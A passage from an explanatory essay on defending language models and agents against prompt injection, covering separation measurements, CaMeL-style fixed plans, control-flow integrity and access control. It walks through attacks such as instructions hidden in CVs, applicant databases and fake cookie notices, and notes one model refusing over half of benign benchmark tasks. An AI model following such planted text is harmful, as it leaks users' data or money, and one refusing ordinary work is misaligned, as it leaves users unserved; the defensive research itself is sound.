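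The premise would be false if it were about what a trained model represents internally. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether a token came from the instructions or the data. To make this difficult, half of the examples had their data replaced with text that read like an instruction. In ordinary models, the classifiers became reliable after several layers of processing. So the models do contain information about which text is which, but nothing forces their output to reflect it.

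The fact that a model produces "only the next token" is also weaker evidence than it sounds that the model cannot separate instructions from data. A model that always treated a CV as data would still produce its answers one token at a time. The important question is how reliably training makes a model treat the CV as data, and researchers can measure that.

### Measuring separation

Zverev and colleagues define separation by moving a piece of text and observing whether the model's behaviour changes. A model *g* takes an instruction *s* and some data *d*. The researchers add a probe *x*, a short request unrelated to the task, to either the instruction or the data. The separation score is the average difference between the two resulting distributions of output:

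sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here *D* measures how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over many choices of *s*, *d* and *x*. The score is zero for a model that responds identically wherever the probe appears, and high for one that carries out the probe only when it is among the instructions.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because there are too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that is unlikely to appear otherwise. In one test, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score covers only the probes that the model answers when they are placed among the instructions, and it is the fraction of these that the model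 does not answer when they are placed in the data. If a model answers 80 out of 100 probes as instructions and 20 of those 80 as data, its score is 60/80, or 75%.

The nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 such tests when the researchers simply put the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, well below the older GPT-3.5's 56.6%. The researchers suggest that more capable models can more easily do both tasks at once. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) also reports an inverse scaling law, in which larger models are less robust to harmless stray instructions such as to-do notes and formatting hints.

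These low scores are partly due to the test's set-up. Developers train chat models to answer requests in the user's message, so a model is hardly misbehaving if it answers when that message asks what a group of crows is called. When the researchers told GPT-4 explicitly which text to treat as data, its score rose to 95.3%, though it still carried out hundreds of probes that it should have ignored. GPT-4 had also helped generate the test set, which may have given it an advantage.

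Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But it also lowered their average success rate at answering the probes when these were proper instructions, from 67.8% to 50.0%. Llama 2's rate fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. A parameterised query has no comparable drawback, since the database still runs every legitimate command.

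The probes were also harmless, and nobody had optimised them to succeed. A score of 95% on such probes is weak evidence of performance on text that an attacker has refined until it works, much as a checksum's error rate on random noise was weak evidence of its performance against Eve.

### What ASIDE changes

ASIDE tries to give the model the boundary that it lacks. In an ordinary model, each token has one embedding, a list of numbers that represents it at the input. The word "transfer" has the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email. ASIDE gives the word a different embedding when it occurs in data, by taking the numbers in pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees:

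(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, …) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃, …)

The application decides which text counts as data. An email program, for instance, marks the user's request as instructions and every incoming email as data, and ordinary code then rotates the emails' embeddings. An attacker can write anything in an email but cannot stop the rotation. This part works like a parameterised query, because the label is separate from the text and nothing written in the text can change it.

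The researchers then trained the models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, none of which contained attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same examples without the rotation, using special tokens and a written explanation to mark the data. The table gives results for four of the models, with the ordinary version's figure before the arrow and ASIDE's after it. In the email and web test, attackers hide instructions in material such as emails, web pages and tables. In the "hacked" test, the injected text is an instruction to print "hacked", and it appears both before and after the data.

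| Model | Separation score (higher is better) | Attack success, email and web test | Attack success, "hacked" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% → 81.0% | 19.0% → 4.8% | 45.3% → 50.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% → 80.9% | 15.8% → 3.0% | 54.6% → 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% → 64.1% | 18.3% → 14.5% | 50.2% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% → 71.4% | 10.2% → 2.8% | 45.3% → 7.6% |

Separation improved in every model, mostly with little loss of usefulness. Protection against attacks was uneven, and one model became slightly easier to attack on the "hacked" test. The rotation seems to cause the improvement, because an otherwise unchanged ASIDE model followed the injected text almost twice as often when the researchers gave that text ordinary embeddings.

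With ASIDE, a classifier could distinguish instructions from data with 100% accuracy from the first layer. Injections still succeeded, so labeling data perfectly is not enough to prevent them. Once a value is labeled as data, a database engine never parses it as a command. ASIDE's rotated embeddings, however, enter the same network as all the others, and training determines what the network does with them.

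*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) similarly relies on training. It wraps every instruction and piece of data in a typed block with its own identifier, and trains models to carry out only the instructions named in an explicit call. The format resembles a parameterised query quite closely, but the model still has to learn to follow it.

### How current models stand up to attack

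*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that bypassed 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models through material the models read while working. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

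Developers have since reported further progress. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that no attacks on browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Anthropic calls a newer model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust so far on an external benchmark of this kind.

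By OpenAI's figures, its models are much worse at resisting instructions hidden in data than attacks made directly through chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, but on 3.77% of those hidden in material an agent was processing. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87% for the later GPT-6 Sol.

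Results depend heavily on who designs the attacks. The security company PromptArmor tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

Even a test with no successful attacks provides much weaker assurance than the guarantee for a database. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty, since 0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05. Attackers don't choose at random, and they can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance, the lowest rate in the competition, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of success. That risk may be acceptable for an agent that summarises restaurant reviews, but probably not for one that can make payments.

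So the measurements support the claim that training can make prompt injection much rarer. They are consistent with David C's view that nobody has eliminated it, but they do not show whether anybody could.

### The inseparability theorem

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue mathematically that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in any model that processes instructions and data together without an enforced separation.

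The paper considers a prompt made of a trusted part *s* and an untrusted part *u*. Some of the model's outputs are control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. Let *C*(*s*, *u*) be the probabilities of the possible decisions. The paper calls a model's control "semantic-faithful" if it satisfies this rule for every *s*, *u* and *u′*:

if *u* and *u′* have the same meaning, then *C*(*s*, *u*) = *C*(*s*, *u′*)

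A model may refuse a request because of its content, but the encoding should make no difference. For example, the model should make the same decision if the request is written in base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits.

The proof has three parts. One concerns how well anything could identify the source of a piece of text from the model's representation of it. Suppose trusted and untrusted text are equally common. The lowest achievable error rate is then

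*P* = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. Suppose, for example, that representations fall into two regions. Trusted text lands in region A 95% of the time, and untrusted text lands in region B 95% of the time. The distance is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so *P* = ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.05. The best strategy is to guess "trusted" for A and "untrusted" for B, which is wrong one time in twenty.

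The paper's own data provide a more realistic number. Pant and colleagues compared how often each token occurs in system prompts and in users' messages. With the vocabulary of the model Mistral 7B, the two frequency distributions overlapped by 0.547. TV is one minus the overlap, or 0.453, which makes *P* about 0.27. Someone who saw single tokens without context would misjudge their source about 27% of the time, because words like "the" and "write" are common in both.

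Another part of the proof concerns attention, which combines information from different positions in a model's input. The state that produces a control decision is partly a weighted sum over trusted tokens and partly one over untrusted tokens. If the untrusted tokens all had zero weight, the model could not read the CV. Untrusted text therefore always enters the computation behind a control decision.

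The remaining part is that training covers only a finite number of the ways to encode a given meaning, while the possible encodings are infinite, or at least astronomically many. Correct behaviour on the encodings covered in training therefore cannot prove correct behaviour on the rest. From these three parts, the paper concludes that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

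### Weak points in the proof

Trusted and untrusted text overlap in raw embeddings, but the paper only assumes that they also overlap in the internal states that produce decisions. Context can reveal where a word came from even when the word itself does not, and the classifiers in the ASIDE study became reliable by using it. Pant and colleagues reply that a model with fully separate representations could not process user input properly. ASIDE is a counterexample, because its models remain useful with two sets of embeddings that are separate at the input.

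They also measured the distance between Llama 3.1 8B's internal states for system prompts and those for user messages. It rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer. But their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, can take values like these even when two distributions do not overlap. The texts also came from different collections, so some of the distance probably reflects differences in subject and style.

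The final step of the proof is a more serious problem. The proof shows that training on some encodings does not certify the model's behaviour on a new one, but its conclusion that the rule therefore "fails" for that encoding does not follow. The model may still satisfy the rule there, even though its training doesn't certify that it will. For example, a model that refused every request would be useless, but it would satisfy the rule on every encoding, however few examples it had been trained on.

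The theorem supports only the conclusion that good behaviour on training examples does not guarantee good behaviour on other inputs. The same is true of a database engine, which nobody can test on every possible surname. Confidence in parameterised queries comes from reading the engine's code and seeing that values never reach the parser. The theorem does not address whether anyone could establish something similar by analysing a model's weights.

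The rule is also an odd stand-in for resistance to prompt injection. The paper's cautious version of "same meaning" covers only changes of encoding and the addition of meaningless text. A model that approved every CV containing a request for approval, in whatever encoding, would satisfy that version while following every injected request. A broader version could treat a CV with the hidden request as equivalent to the same CV without it for the purpose of scoring candidates. That would cover prompt injection, but someone would have to specify for each application which parts of a text are relevant.

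In the paper's own experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request in all five attacks. The attacks changed the length and phrasing of the refusals, which Pant and colleagues accept is not strictly a violation of the rule. Their better evidence comes from earlier work on adversarial suffixes, strings of near-meaningless tokens that made several models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Such compliance does violate the rule, but failures in particular models don't show that every such model must fail.

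Finally, the theorem excludes architectures that enforce separation. These include models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, models that block attention between certain parts of the input, and agents in which an external program authorises tool calls. The last exclusion covers any agent whose runtime decides which actions to allow, so the theorem applies to a model but not to a well-designed agent built around it. Pant and colleagues also count ASIDE as exempt, but attacks on it still succeed, so exemption from the theorem does not make a system secure.

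### The claimed isomorphism with buffer overflows

Pant and colleagues also describe a "structural isomorphism" between prompt injection and buffer overflows. In their table, shared memory corresponds to the shared embedding space, the program counter to attention, and a machine instruction to a token of the system prompt. An isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that preserves the relations between the parts. The paper lists pairs but does not show that the relations match, and it says that the proof does not use the comparison.

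The analogy between the program counter and attention breaks down in a way that affects the defence. A program counter points to one address at a time, while attention draws on many positions at once, in varying proportions. A processor fetches instructions and reads data in separate operations, so when it fetches an instruction it can check whether the memory is marked executable and refuse if it isn't. A model reads a sentence in a CV and is influenced by it through the same operation, so there is no separate execution step at which hardware or software could intervene.

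Pant and colleagues use the comparison to predict that prompt injection will need several layers of defence over a long period. They point out that buffer overflows took about three decades to contain. AMD introduced its no-execute bit only in 2003, and attackers soon found ways around it. This history is a reasonable argument against relying on a single defence. It is much weaker evidence of how long the work will take, because the comparison gives no reason to expect AI research now to move at the pace of hardware design in the 1990s.

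### Instructions that an agent should follow

Even a perfect boundary would not suit every agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents often have to follow instructions they find while working. An agent may learn from a web page how to use an unfamiliar programming interface, or a user may install a "skill", a file of instructions for a kind of task. Someone might ask an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests. An agent that never acted on instructions in data would fail in all of these cases.

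Another important difference from SQL injection would remain even if someone built a model that perfectly separated instructions from data. The programmer of the recruitment website knows the whole command in advance, apart from one surname. No legitimate surname needs to add a condition to the query, so nothing is lost by having the database treat it only as data. A user who asks an agent to fix a bug usually hasn't worked out the steps, and some of them may be in a bug report that a stranger wrote.

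Web browsers are a closer comparison, as the same paper suggests. They routinely run code from other sites but restrict what that code can reach. However, a browser can usually identify which address a script came from, whereas the source of an instruction is hard to establish once a model has mixed it with the rest of the prompt.

Separation would also fail to stop some attacks. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and a criminal has altered the account number, the agent can treat the invoice purely as data and still pay the criminal. A parameterised query has the same limitation, because it doesn't prevent someone from storing a false address in the database.

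*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* proposes the more modest aim of letting a model learn from untrusted text without letting that text change its goals, permissions or the rules for its tools. Ordinary code can enforce some of this when the task has a fixed form. The recruitment system needs only a score from each CV, so its programmer can give the model no tools and write a runtime that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 10. The hidden sentence might still turn a 3 into a 10, but it could not make the system send an email or open another candidate's file. For tasks with more steps, systems such as CaMeL fix the plan before the model reads any untrusted data.

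## Control-flow integrity

Control-flow integrity is a defence that restricts an ordinary program to jumps and calls fixed in advance. Fixing an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted input is a version of the same defence. The idea is quite powerful when applied to the agent built around a language model, but nearly useless for the model itself.

### Attacks made from the program's own code

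Attackers get past write-xor-execute memory by reusing code that the program already contains. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) demonstrates this on a short function that finds the median of a list of numbers. The function copies the list into a buffer without checking that it fits, then sorts the copy by calling a comparison function, whose address it keeps in memory.

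An attacker supplies a list that is too long. The excess overwrites the stored address, and the next comparison jumps to four bytes in the middle of an unrelated function. The processor uses the stack pointer to find return addresses, and those four bytes move the pointer to data the attacker has written. A function normally ends with a return instruction, which takes the next address off the stack and jumps to it. The attacker's data is a series of such addresses, and it works as a program because each address leads to a fragment of existing code that runs and then returns to the next address. The exploit gave Abadi and colleagues full control of a Windows XP system whose hardware blocked the execution of data.

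This technique is now called return-oriented programming. Write-xor-execute cannot stop it because it runs only legitimate code in executable memory, but in the wrong order.

### A label at every destination

Control-flow integrity restricts the order in which a program's instructions can run. A tool analyses the finished program and builds a control-flow graph, which lists the places that each jump, call or return may lead to. Most jumps always go to the same place, so the tool can check them once, before the program runs. The others read their destination from memory at run time, and an attacker may have changed it, so the tool adds a check before each one that the destination is in the graph.

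In an example from Abadi and colleagues, a program sorts one list in ascending order and another in descending order. It calls a general function, `sort`, and passes it the address of a comparison function, either `lt` ("less than") or `gt` ("greater than"). The tool writes the label 17 at the start of both comparison functions. Just before `sort` calls one of them, the added code checks the destination for this label and stops the program if it is missing. Returns are checked the same way. Both comparison functions may return only to a place labeled 23, and `sort` only to a place labeled 55. The attack on the median function fails at its first jump, because the middle of an unrelated function has no label.

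These labels are slightly too permissive. The program calls `sort` twice, so two return points carry the label 55, and an attacker could make the first call return to where the second call should. Keeping a protected extra copy of the return addresses prevents this. On standard benchmarks, programs took 16% longer on average with the labels alone and 21% longer with the protected copy added. *Control-Flow Integrity: Precision, Security, and Performance*, a later comparison of the many variants, reports that several production compilers now include some form of the defence.

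Abadi and colleagues also proved that the checks work, for a simplified processor. Their attacker is very strong and can rewrite all of the program's data at any moment. Let *pc* be the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, and let succ(*pc*) be the set of addresses that the graph permits after it. If the tool has added its checks correctly, every step of the program is one of two kinds:

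- a step by the attacker, which may change any data but leaves *pc* as it was
- a step by the program, after which the new *pc* belongs to succ(old *pc*)

The proof goes step by step, showing that if the program has stayed on the graph so far, the next check keeps it there. It assumes three things: the bit patterns of the labels appear nowhere else in the code, the program cannot modify its code, and it cannot execute data. Abadi and colleagues warn that "assumptions are often vulnerabilities". If the program could execute data, for example, an attacker could write new code into data memory with the right label in front, and the check would let the program jump to it.

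### Attacks that stay on the graph

The theorem assumes that the attacker can change any data, and some attacks only require changing data. Suppose a program stores a 1 in memory if the user is an administrator and a 0 otherwise. An attacker who changes the 0 to a 1 gets the administrator's menu. The program reaches that menu through a branch its programmers wrote, so every check passes.

Abadi and colleagues examined well-known exploits by hand and found that control-flow integrity would have stopped most of them. The exceptions were the Nimda worm and a few similar attacks, which used a badly parsed web address or other input to make a program launch a command shell. The program followed only permitted paths in doing so.

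The defence is valuable despite this gap because most exploits have to leave the graph. The harmful action usually has its own code, which the program would not otherwise reach, or would not reach with the attacker's values. So control-flow integrity works because ordinary code can check each jump against a fixed graph and because most attacks need a forbidden jump.

### The model as the target

A language model runs on an ordinary program, so an engineer could already add these checks to it, but they would not detect the instruction that a candidate hid in a CV in the recruitment example. The program turns the CV into numbers, multiplies them by the weights of each layer in turn, and selects a token. It would do the same multiplications on different numbers if the hidden sentence were removed. A longer text makes some loops run more times, and some models send different tokens through different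 blocks of weights, but the control-flow graph contains all those paths, so the checks would allow them.

The program would therefore pass every check while the model followed the candidate's hidden instruction. Abadi's theorem would still hold, because the hidden sentence changes data, which the theorem allows an attacker to do, and leaves the program counter on the control-flow graph.

A model can run with full control-flow integrity and still be manipulated. It uses the same code to approve a candidate as to reject one, so an attacker can change its decision without a forbidden jump. This critical disanalogy is easy to miss because the property itself carries over perfectly. A company could truthfully advertise that its model runs with full control-flow integrity, and a customer might well assume that this helps against prompt injection. The checks would still help protect the software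 that serves the model from someone exploiting a buffer overflow, but they don't constrain the model's decisions.

### The agent as the target

An agent is a better place to look for a control-flow graph, because most of its harmful actions are tool calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's control flow as the selection and order of its tool calls. Under the paper's definition, an agent has control-flow integrity if it keeps to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

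The usual agent loop has no such plan. The model reads each result and then chooses the next tool, so any tool call can follow any other, and a sentence in an email can determine which call comes next.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives the agent a plan. It builds on a design that Willison proposed two years earlier. In that design, a planning model reads the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead. In CaMeL, the planning model writes its decisions as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

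The interpreter also labels values. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Each time the plan calls a tool, the interpreter can check the labels against a security policy.

### One email, step by step

Suppose Dana asks her agent to email priya@example.com the report that Priya requests in her latest message. Priya's message quotes a note from a supplier, and someone has planted an instruction in that note to send the payroll file to Eve. The plan might look like this:

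```
message = get_latest_email(sender="priya@example.com")
name = ask_quarantined_model("Which file does Priya want?", message)
report = get_file(name)
send_email(to="priya@example.com", attachment=report)
```

1. The planning model writes these four lines from Dana's request and the tool descriptions, before anything opens Priya's message.
2. The interpreter fetches the message and stores it, with a label showing that it came from the inbox.
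3. The quarantined model reads the message, including the planted instruction. It cannot send anything to Eve, because it can only return a value. But the instruction may fool it into returning `payroll.xlsx` instead of `q3-report.pdf`.
4. The interpreter fetches whichever file the quarantined model named. The payroll file's label lists Dana and the finance team as its permitted readers.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a policy that the recipient must be a permitted reader of the attachment. Priya may not read the payroll file, so the interpreter refuses.

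Eve received nothing because no line of the fixed plan sends anything to her, but only the labels and the policy kept the payroll file from Priya. If Dana's company had written no policy, or if Priya had been a permitted reader, the agent would have sent her the wrong file. If Dana had asked the agent to use whatever address Priya gives in her message, the recipient would also have come from untrusted text. The attacker could then have tried to put Eve's address there, and only a policy could have stopped it.

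The guarantee therefore closely resembles Abadi's, with the plan in place of the graph and the interpreter in place of the checks. An attacker who plants text in an email, like one who rewrites data memory, can change values and influence which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but cannot add a step. The guarantee is only that the email had no part in writing the plan, so the planning model might still write a bad one.

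Both parts of the original fact hold here, though the second holds less fully. Ordinary code checks each step against a plan the attacker cannot influence, and many attacks on agents need a step that the user's task would never include.

The main difference from the original is where the graph comes from. Abadi's tool derives it from a finished program, whereas CaMeL's planning model writes a new one for every request. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives it from past behaviour. It records an agent's runs during a trial period and afterwards allows one tool to follow another only if it did so in a recorded run. This avoids planning ahead, but the graph is looser because it covers everything that any user legitimately did. If some user once had the agent read a file and then send an email, an attacker's text could trigger the same sequence, and only AgentGuardian's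 separate limits on each tool's inputs could block it. The method also assumes that nobody attacked the agent during the trial.

### Data that turns back into instructions

Abadi's proof assumes that a program cannot execute data. CaMeL similarly assumes that untrusted text never reaches a planning model. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this second assumption fails when agents call other agents.

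In one test, a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, was asked to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled this text as a stored value and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, which included the instruction, into its message to a third agent, which sends notifications and treats incoming messages as its user's requests. The third agent's planning model read the instruction and wrote a plan with an extra step, which emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

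Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that if agents can freely pass the output of one tool to another, any system of two or more agents with an untrusted tool has some request that lets untrusted data shape a plan, even if every agent is secure on its own.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of values, which it does not. The interpreter is supposed to reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This is essentially a parameterised query, the database fix that Willison hoped for. That fix fails inside a model but works between agents, because a planning model can refer to a value without reading it, much as a database engine can compare a surname without parsing it.

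The remedy works only if the interpreter correctly tracks which values depend on which, and CaMeL's sometimes doesn't. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL's interpreter updates a variable's label only when a line of the plan changes the variable, but an unchanged variable can also reveal information. If a plan changes a value when the bank balance is low, an unchanged value reveals that the balance is not low, yet its label still marks it as public. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, as Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge, so the current software falls a little short of the guarantee they prove for the design.

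### Attack rates and lost tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured both versions on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks involving office work, banking, Slack and travel, with attacks planted in what the agent reads. They divided the tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked cases for each model and defence. They switched off the security policies, so the results show what the fixed plan achieves alone. Each cell of the table gives the result with no CaMeL, then with CaMeL in each agent, then with multi-CaMeL.

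| Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 73.2% → 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0.0% → 0.0% | 91.1% → 84.4% → 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% → 0.0% | 78.4% → 38.1% → 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% → 0.0% | 76.3% → 42.3% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0.0% → 0.0% | 27.8% → 13.4% → 7.2% |

Fable 5 refused more than half of the tasks even when they contained no attack, perhaps because it recognised them as a security benchmark. Its completion figures therefore cover only the 45 tasks it did not refuse.

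On average, CaMeL cut successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded all used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped those too. But the older models completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL, and GPT-4.1 completed fewer than half as many as without it. The newer models lost much less because they are better at planning a whole task blind, which is hard. A second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, showed a similar trend, with an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across all five models but 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

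GPT-5.5's row shows that the model resisted every attack without CaMeL and completed fewer tasks with it. These results alone don't rule out using CaMeL, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and fairly old, and people who adapt their attacks have beaten every leading model they have tried. CaMeL gives GPT-5.5 a guarantee about attacks that nobody has tried yet, which a benchmark of known attacks cannot measure.

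Protecting the values reduces task completion further. Garby and colleagues reran the original single-agent CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Turning on its policies cut the completion rate from 67% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2, and from 71% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so these percentages are rough, but the drop is too large to be noise. Garby and colleagues cite a similar loss in TypeGuard, a system with comparable policies, which went from completing 15 of 21 Slack tasks to completing 8.

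They also sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack by what each attack requires. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or a file that a plan for the user's task would never include, so a fixed plan should stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contains the steps the attacker needs, such as a payment, and the attacker only has to change a value.

### Values and branches that an attacker can choose

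Attacks that only change values are therefore the obvious way around CaMeL, much as changing the administrator flag gets around Abadi's checks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests such attacks, which plant false data instead of instructions. CaMeL's fixed plan cut their success rate by only about half, because the quarantined model still extracted false values from the text. Turning on the usual policies helped little. Only the strictest label tracking stopped every attack. Writing complete policies for real workplaces is also much harder than writing them for a benchmark.

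Policies also need tool calls that show what an action does. A rule can refer to the recipient of an email, but an agent that operates a computer through its screen mostly makes calls such as "click at this position", which might close a window or transfer money. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planning model cannot see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear there. Its plans averaged 39.7 branches and 41.1 tool calls, compared with 3.7 and 4.9 for AgentDojo.

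It is rather surprising that this works at all. The defended agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On first attempts, the figure was about 28%.

All these branches give an attacker more to choose from. Most of the plans include a routine for dismissing cookie notices, since so many websites show one. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, an attack they call branch steering. The model that reads the screen classified it as a cookie notice, so the agent followed that routine and clicked on the advertisement, which led to the attacker's website. The researchers tested two defenses, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model to check the first one's output, and found attacks that got past both. Branch steering doesn't violate control-flow integrity,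 because the agent takes only actions that its plan allows.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A fixed plan suits some tasks badly even when nobody is attacking. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent reads the issue, finds that it depends on another one, and sensibly decides to summarise both. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its planning model allowed for the possibility in advance. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the CaMeL agents' failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. In some of those tasks, the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result.

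Planning one step at a time doesn't solve the problem if the planning model still can't see the results. Microsoft's FIDES system works roughly this way, calling the planning model before every action but hiding the tools' output from it. Foerster and colleagues found that FIDES did about as well as CaMeL on the computer tasks, but used about 30 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used about twice as many.

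A planning model can also satisfy the rule in a way that defeats its purpose. One of the banking tasks is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's planning model sometimes wrote a loop that reads each instruction and has a branch for every available tool. With the policies off, whoever wrote the file could call any tool, even though the agent kept to its plan. Control-flow integrity protects the agent only as far as the graph restricts it, and any graph that lets the agent finish this task has to be very permissive.

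This helps explain the claim in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* that policies such as control-flow integrity specify whether a traditional system should execute new instructions, and that agents have no equivalent. CaMeL appears to be the equivalent, and the paper itself discusses it as a promising way to enforce policies on a model's plans. The claim gives the original control-flow integrity too much credit. Abadi's version cannot decide which new instructions are acceptable. It assumes that a program gains no new code while running, and Abadi and colleagues admit that programs which generate or load code unexpectedly are a problem for it. They could accept this limitation because most software is "rather static".

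CaMeL applies the same assumption to agents, where it fits much less well because agents often have to follow instructions they find while working. The paper is right that agents lack a rule for accepting some of these instructions and refusing others, but control-flow integrity never supplied such a rule for ordinary programs either.

Garby and colleagues built an agent, RANDORI, whose planning model can declare in advance that specific untrusted data is acceptable for a specific purpose, such as using a file's contents to make a payment. The model first tests its plan in a simulated environment, so it can correct mistakes without seeing real untrusted text. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on, though it enforces only some of those policies. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent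 to make whatever payment a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing the model's ability to make such declarations blocks this attack, but it also prevents RANDORI from paying the honest version of the bill.

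## Access control and isolation around a model

When RANDORI paid an attacker's bill, it had permission to make the payment. Access control determines what permissions a program has, and isolation keeps the program away from everything else. Of all the security ideas that people apply to AI, these two have the strongest case for working, because they apply directly to much of an agent, without an analogy.

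### Why the runtime needs no analogy

When a model requests a file, the runtime sends the request to the operating system, which checks whether the runtime's account may read the file and denies the request if it may not. The operating system applies the same check to every process, including a spreadsheet program or a virus. Since the runtime is a process, we can deduce that it will be denied files it lacks permission to read, whether or not a language model resembles a phone app or a human user.

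*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* ends by proposing viewing agent security as "an instance of computer security", and for the runtime this is literally true. Access control works because the kernel stands between every process and the hardware and applies its rules without relying on the process to behave well. It works the same way whether a programmer, a criminal or a model chose the request. If the kernel has no relevant bugs, access control can guarantee that a process stays within those rules.

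Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reviews two years of running agents inside containers and virtual machines (simulated computers with their own files and operating system). The standard isolation software was dependable, but a network proxy that Anthropic's engineers had written themselves failed. Security engineers would have expected this whatever program was running inside, since attackers had been testing the standard software for years and the proxy was new.

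But a kernel only enforces the rules people give it, and most of the difficulty with agents comes from deciding what those rules should allow.

### Four principles and what they mean for an agent

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. Suppose Dana asks her agent to add up her train fares from a folder of receipts. The agent only needs to read that folder and write one spreadsheet. If it has no access to her email or the network, instructions hidden in a receipt can make it write the wrong total but can't make it send her data to anyone.

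Complete mediation means that the reference monitor checks every request, by every route. A runtime that restricts its browsing tool to approved websites violates this principle if the model can also reach the network through shell commands. A check can also come too late. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the project. In three vulnerabilities reported by outsiders by January 2026, an attacker's code could run before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed them by making the agent ask first.

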